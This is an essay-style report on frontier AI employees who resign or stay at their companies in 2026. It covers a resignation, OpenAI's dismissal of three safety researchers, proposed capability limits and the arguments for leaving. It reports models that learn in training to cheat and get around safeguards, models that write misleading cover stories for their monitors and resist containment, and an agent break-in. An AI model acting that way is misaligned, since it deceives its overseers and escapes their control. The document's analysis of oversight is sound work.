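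One difference was that people still working at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His colleague Samuel Marks added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport found these replies more shocking than Coxon's post.

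Hubinger did not resign. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he considered current models low-risk, which may explain why he could stay at a company whose long-term plans worried him so much. Coxon's exit may also have made it easier for Hubinger to speak, since he only had to confirm an accusation a former colleague had already made, and Anthropic would have found it awkward to punish him under public scrutiny.

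### What followed the warnings

That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with its rivals, but warned that the rivals might refuse. Within days of the resignation, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had also agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but all three men had other reasons. OpenAI had already paused some of its training, and Altman had discussed pacing with White House officials earlier in the summer, as Siddiqui noted. In late August, METR had published its findings on the break-in. In July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading companies had released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to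 develop ways to slow automated AI development. It eventually had 1,171 signatures. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI backed it from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

Coxon therefore probably had more effect on when Altman spoke about a joint slowdown than on what he thought of the idea. There is also no public sign that the companies agreed to one in the following three months.

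Coxon more plausibly influenced Altman's promise on 12 September, four days after the resignation, that OpenAI would give outside safety evaluators much more access. Altman was following Anthropic, which had already expanded evaluators' access, and METR's investigation had shown how useful such access could be. Coxon probably made the promise more urgent but was not its main cause. OpenAI's November pilot programme only partly fulfilled it.

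The effect on politicians is similarly mixed. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that on 15 September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. They may have been responding to Coxon, the summer's break-ins or both. Three weeks later the Associated Press still described Congress as inactive.

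The link is much clearer in New York. Julie Menin, speaker of the City Council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). He told the council he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also described a reckless culture at the companies. The council was considering bills that would require outside approval of AI systems used in the city and give whistleblowers a share of fines paid by companies that break the law.

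Menin asked the companies' representatives to quantify the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer also said companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. ABC News reported that the representatives were open to some of the council's suggestions. Coxon had gained a hearing, but it had not yet led to a new rule.

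David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. It had begun doing both in the summer, so its reply is not evidence that his departure changed anything.

Hubinger's warning is even harder to connect with a decision. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November, and Hubinger, as its head of alignment science, was well placed to argue for the pause. But Amodei had published his own essay about pacing in September, so he may not have needed persuading. Neither man has publicly explained what part Hubinger played.

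### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They also described their dismissals in separate posts on X, and their side is in the table.

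| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied why Astra models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor; METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no examples and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Helped lead the programme on safety cases | Opening an executive's email | She had been granted access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported her mistake within minutes |
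| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for misalignment; worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and senior staff knew about the work |

The researchers also denied giving The Information the material for its September article about a technique that might make Astra harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own attempts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They had heard rumours about a leaked board memo, but said nobody at OpenAI had asked them about one.

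OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe any specific violation. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The word "beyond" suggests some of the alleged violations involved METR, as Korbak maintains.

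In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The same person strongly agreed with the three requests in the researchers' letter, which asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and maintain open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts. Balesni still called the dismissals a pretext. He believed OpenAI had punished the three employees for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

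Both sides could be telling part of the truth. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its rules for the investigation "in real time", so Korbak could have done what his job seemed to require and still broken a rule that managers set later or had never explained. Balesni's account is also consistent with an honest disagreement about which details were sensitive. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even a safety worker, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the evidence.

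But OpenAI's explanation is hard to accept on trust. Wang's mistake, as she describes it, would normally justify a warning and a call to the IT department. If she left out something worse, OpenAI could have told her what it was without telling the public. The company also accused the three publicly while withholding the details. It is impossible to tell from the available evidence whether OpenAI wanted to punish criticism, but its handling of the dismissals would predictably frighten other critics.

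The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI admitted METR to the pilot programme. They also feared that auditors would get less access. The programme's limits are consistent with that fear, but OpenAI might have set those limits anyway to protect its secrets. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Employees who work with METR now have to weigh how openly to answer its questions. An outside investigator doesn't know which records exist or what an odd log entry means, so she needs someone inside who will answer quickly and frankly. If that person can lose his job over how he answers, he will ask a lawyer first or say less. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also help the company, because it could cite the rule an employee had broken.

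Whistleblower law might protect the three less than one would expect. They did not invoke any such law in their letter or say whether they had filed a complaint. California's SB 53 may have covered their jobs, but it does not cover what employees tell outside evaluators such as METR. They wrote the letter after they were dismissed, so it cannot have been the reason. To use SB 53, they would probably have to show that OpenAI had punished them for an earlier warning to managers or officials about a specific and substantial danger.

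### Models that staff did not want released

By November, doubts about safety extended well beyond the people who had left. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) was based on accounts from more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. An unreleased Claude model had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

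The sources gave two technical reasons for their fear. During reinforcement learning, a capable model can learn to earn rewards by cheating, including getting around its safeguards. The most advanced models also showed less of their reasoning, and some wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people and systems monitoring them. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain.

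Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with their help. That would keep the models from criminals but would not prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It would also leave a few companies in sole control of extremely powerful systems.

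OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that it had recently delayed pretraining one model to improve security.

The account is good evidence that a serious internal dispute existed, because it drew on two dozen sources, far more than the one or two behind many reports about AI companies, and neither company denied that the debate was taking place. But it cannot show how many employees were on each side, because the two firms employ thousands of people and those who talk to reporters are likely to be among the most worried. It also cannot show what any particular model did in a test.

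Six days after the article appeared, Amodei wrote publicly about Anthropic's pause on releases. Staff objections may have contributed to the pause. Staff who objected would have been in an unusually strong position, because several employees said executives had lost sight of how severe the risks were, and the company had just sold shares to the public. An accident after so many internal warnings would have been very hard to explain to investors. But the article probably did not cause the pause, because Anthropic had stopped releasing the models before Amodei wrote about it.

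### The proposed limits on capability

Also on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

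The proposal used a measure suggested by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If there are N words and these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity that companies could not go below without stronger safeguards. The measure is attractive because it gives one number for very different models, and it tends to improve steadily as companies use more compute for pretraining.

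Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. However, he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is the most serious one for safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its agents more powerful with the same method that teaches them to cheat. A workable agreement would probably also need direct tests of dangerous abilities, although companies find those harder to standardise and models may recognise them.

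By early December the companies had proposed and criticised limits but had not agreed on any. Insiders had still influenced the discussion. Wang and her colleagues credit her with coining the term "pacing" for this kind of deliberate slowdown, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement that made it popular, as did Pachocki and Kaplan. Two months after OpenAI dismissed Wang, its leaders were promoting a version of pacing.

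### The case for staying

80,000 Hours and *Several promising software engineers have asked me* had already disagreed about how much one concerned employee can achieve. *OpenAI defected but we can take honest actions* was more pessimistic than either, arguing that safety researchers could no longer improve OpenAI from inside and that critics should increase the pressure from outside. Events in 2026 gave both sides of the dispute better evidence.

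Employees can learn things that outsiders cannot. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, acknowledged in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that staff have vastly more information and resources than the public, even as he urged people to quit. To find out why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example, Korbak needed details of its training that OpenAI does not publish.

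People who leave can talk more freely about what they know. Kokotajlo gave this as one of his reasons for resigning from OpenAI in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance of companies fully automating AI research by the end of 2028. But former insiders' knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they come to rely on people who stayed. Kokotajlo had been away from OpenAI for more than two years, and he quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, to describe how its researchers now depend on AI.

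Joe Benton took a position between the two, leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, where he could examine several companies without working for any of them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. METR can publish findings that an employee might have to keep secret. But it still needs the companies' permission to see their records, and the report on the break-in describes its own investigation as brief.

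Control of safety tests is a stronger reason to stay, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The cancellation is the clearest evidence against the claim that insiders can no longer improve the company. Sceptics can answer that the next bad test result may come when OpenAI has more to lose by stopping. But if everyone who runs such tests left, executives would have less reason to stop and would know less about when they should.

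Staff can also change what their profession considers reasonable. The 2023 call for a pause in AI development came mainly from outsiders, and no leading researchers at the frontier companies backed it, according to Huxiu. Founders and chief scientists supported the 2026 statement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed it on the day of its release, arguing that predictions of doom and centralised control were more dangerous, but Meta's chief scientist signed it.

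The objection to the statement is that its signatories asked for very little. They wanted the government to help develop the means to slow AI down but did not commit any company to using them, so a company could support the statement without slowing its own work. The statement was still useful because competitors need an agreed way to slow down together, and because it showed each company that its rivals were willing to discuss doing so. Whether it was more useful than a resignation depends on whether an agreement follows.

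Some people stay so that they will be there if AI suddenly becomes much more capable. No company has publicly reported such a jump, so the July break-in is the nearest available test. Korbak and Balesni were already at OpenAI and could help investigate at once, which someone who had resigned in protest the year before could not have done. But OpenAI's slow response to the agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September shows that being there is not enough. The argument is strongest for people with the authority and training to halt a system, and much weaker for those who merely hope that managers will listen to them in an emergency.

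### The case for leaving

Bengio thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. Other critics worry that safety research may even speed up the race. For example, OpenAI's researchers built tests and monitors that made the suspended long-running model safer and allowed staff to use it again. Without this work, OpenAI might have kept the model switched off for longer, or it might have switched it back on with weaker safeguards.

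Leaving does not necessarily slow AI down either. Dario Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded a competitor, and an ordinary researcher who leaves is likely to be replaced by someone less worried. The best counterargument is that the replacement may not be as good, especially when companies compete fiercely for a small number of experts. A researcher who mainly makes models more capable has a much weaker case for staying than one who designs the tests that could stop them.

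Bengio also invited people who leave to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He was therefore recruiting as well as giving moral advice, but the funding also meets one practical objection to leaving, that there is nowhere else to do serious technical research.

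A respected safety researcher can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Platformer noted in 2024 that Meta, Google and Twitter also hired idealistic people to build safeguards into their products. Hubinger's reputation may reassure applicants that Anthropic is a defensible place to work, even for someone who fears extinction. But he used that reputation to tell the public that the company had no plan for its most important problem, which did not make Anthropic look responsible. Because he worked there, his warning was also much harder to dismiss than an outsider's would have been.

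Staff who stay at a company risk lending it respectability, and the risk is greater when they keep their doubts private. But Hubinger could still end up like the official dissenters Hirschman described if Anthropic carries on as before. He could avoid that by stating which result or decision would make him resign. Managers would then know what they stood to lose, and outsiders could check whether he meant it.

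Money and friendship can keep people at a company longer than they should stay. Bengio described his own "motivated reasoning" before ChatGPT, when he believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He also quoted Coxon, who told Time that colleagues at Anthropic had accepted the race as inevitable. Coxon said they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

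People can resist such pressure, though doing so can be very expensive. Coxon gave up his equity about ten weeks before Anthropic went public. Hubinger and Marks spoke frankly while they still worked at the company, so wealth and loyalty evidently do not silence everyone. But most of the employees who told Axios about their fears in November spoke anonymously. An employee who has stayed for years cannot easily tell whether she was persuaded or merely got used to the risks. She could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her leave, and showing it to a friend who does not work in AI.

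The last argument for leaving is that companies can remove insiders just when they are most needed. Korbak and Balesni helped to investigate OpenAI's worst known accident and were gone within three months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's disputed account of his dismissal in 2024 is similar. According to thezvi, he said that he received a formal warning for his memo to the directors, and that OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company before firing him. If insiders plan to stay quietly for years and object at the decisive moment, managers may notice them before then.

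The reply is that someone who resigns gives up access for certain to avoid a risk of losing it later. Korbak spent his remaining months at OpenAI helping METR inform the public about the break-in, which he could not have done if he had left in June. But Coxon could choose the day he left and explain his reasons before Anthropic said anything about him, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni first had to answer an accusation.
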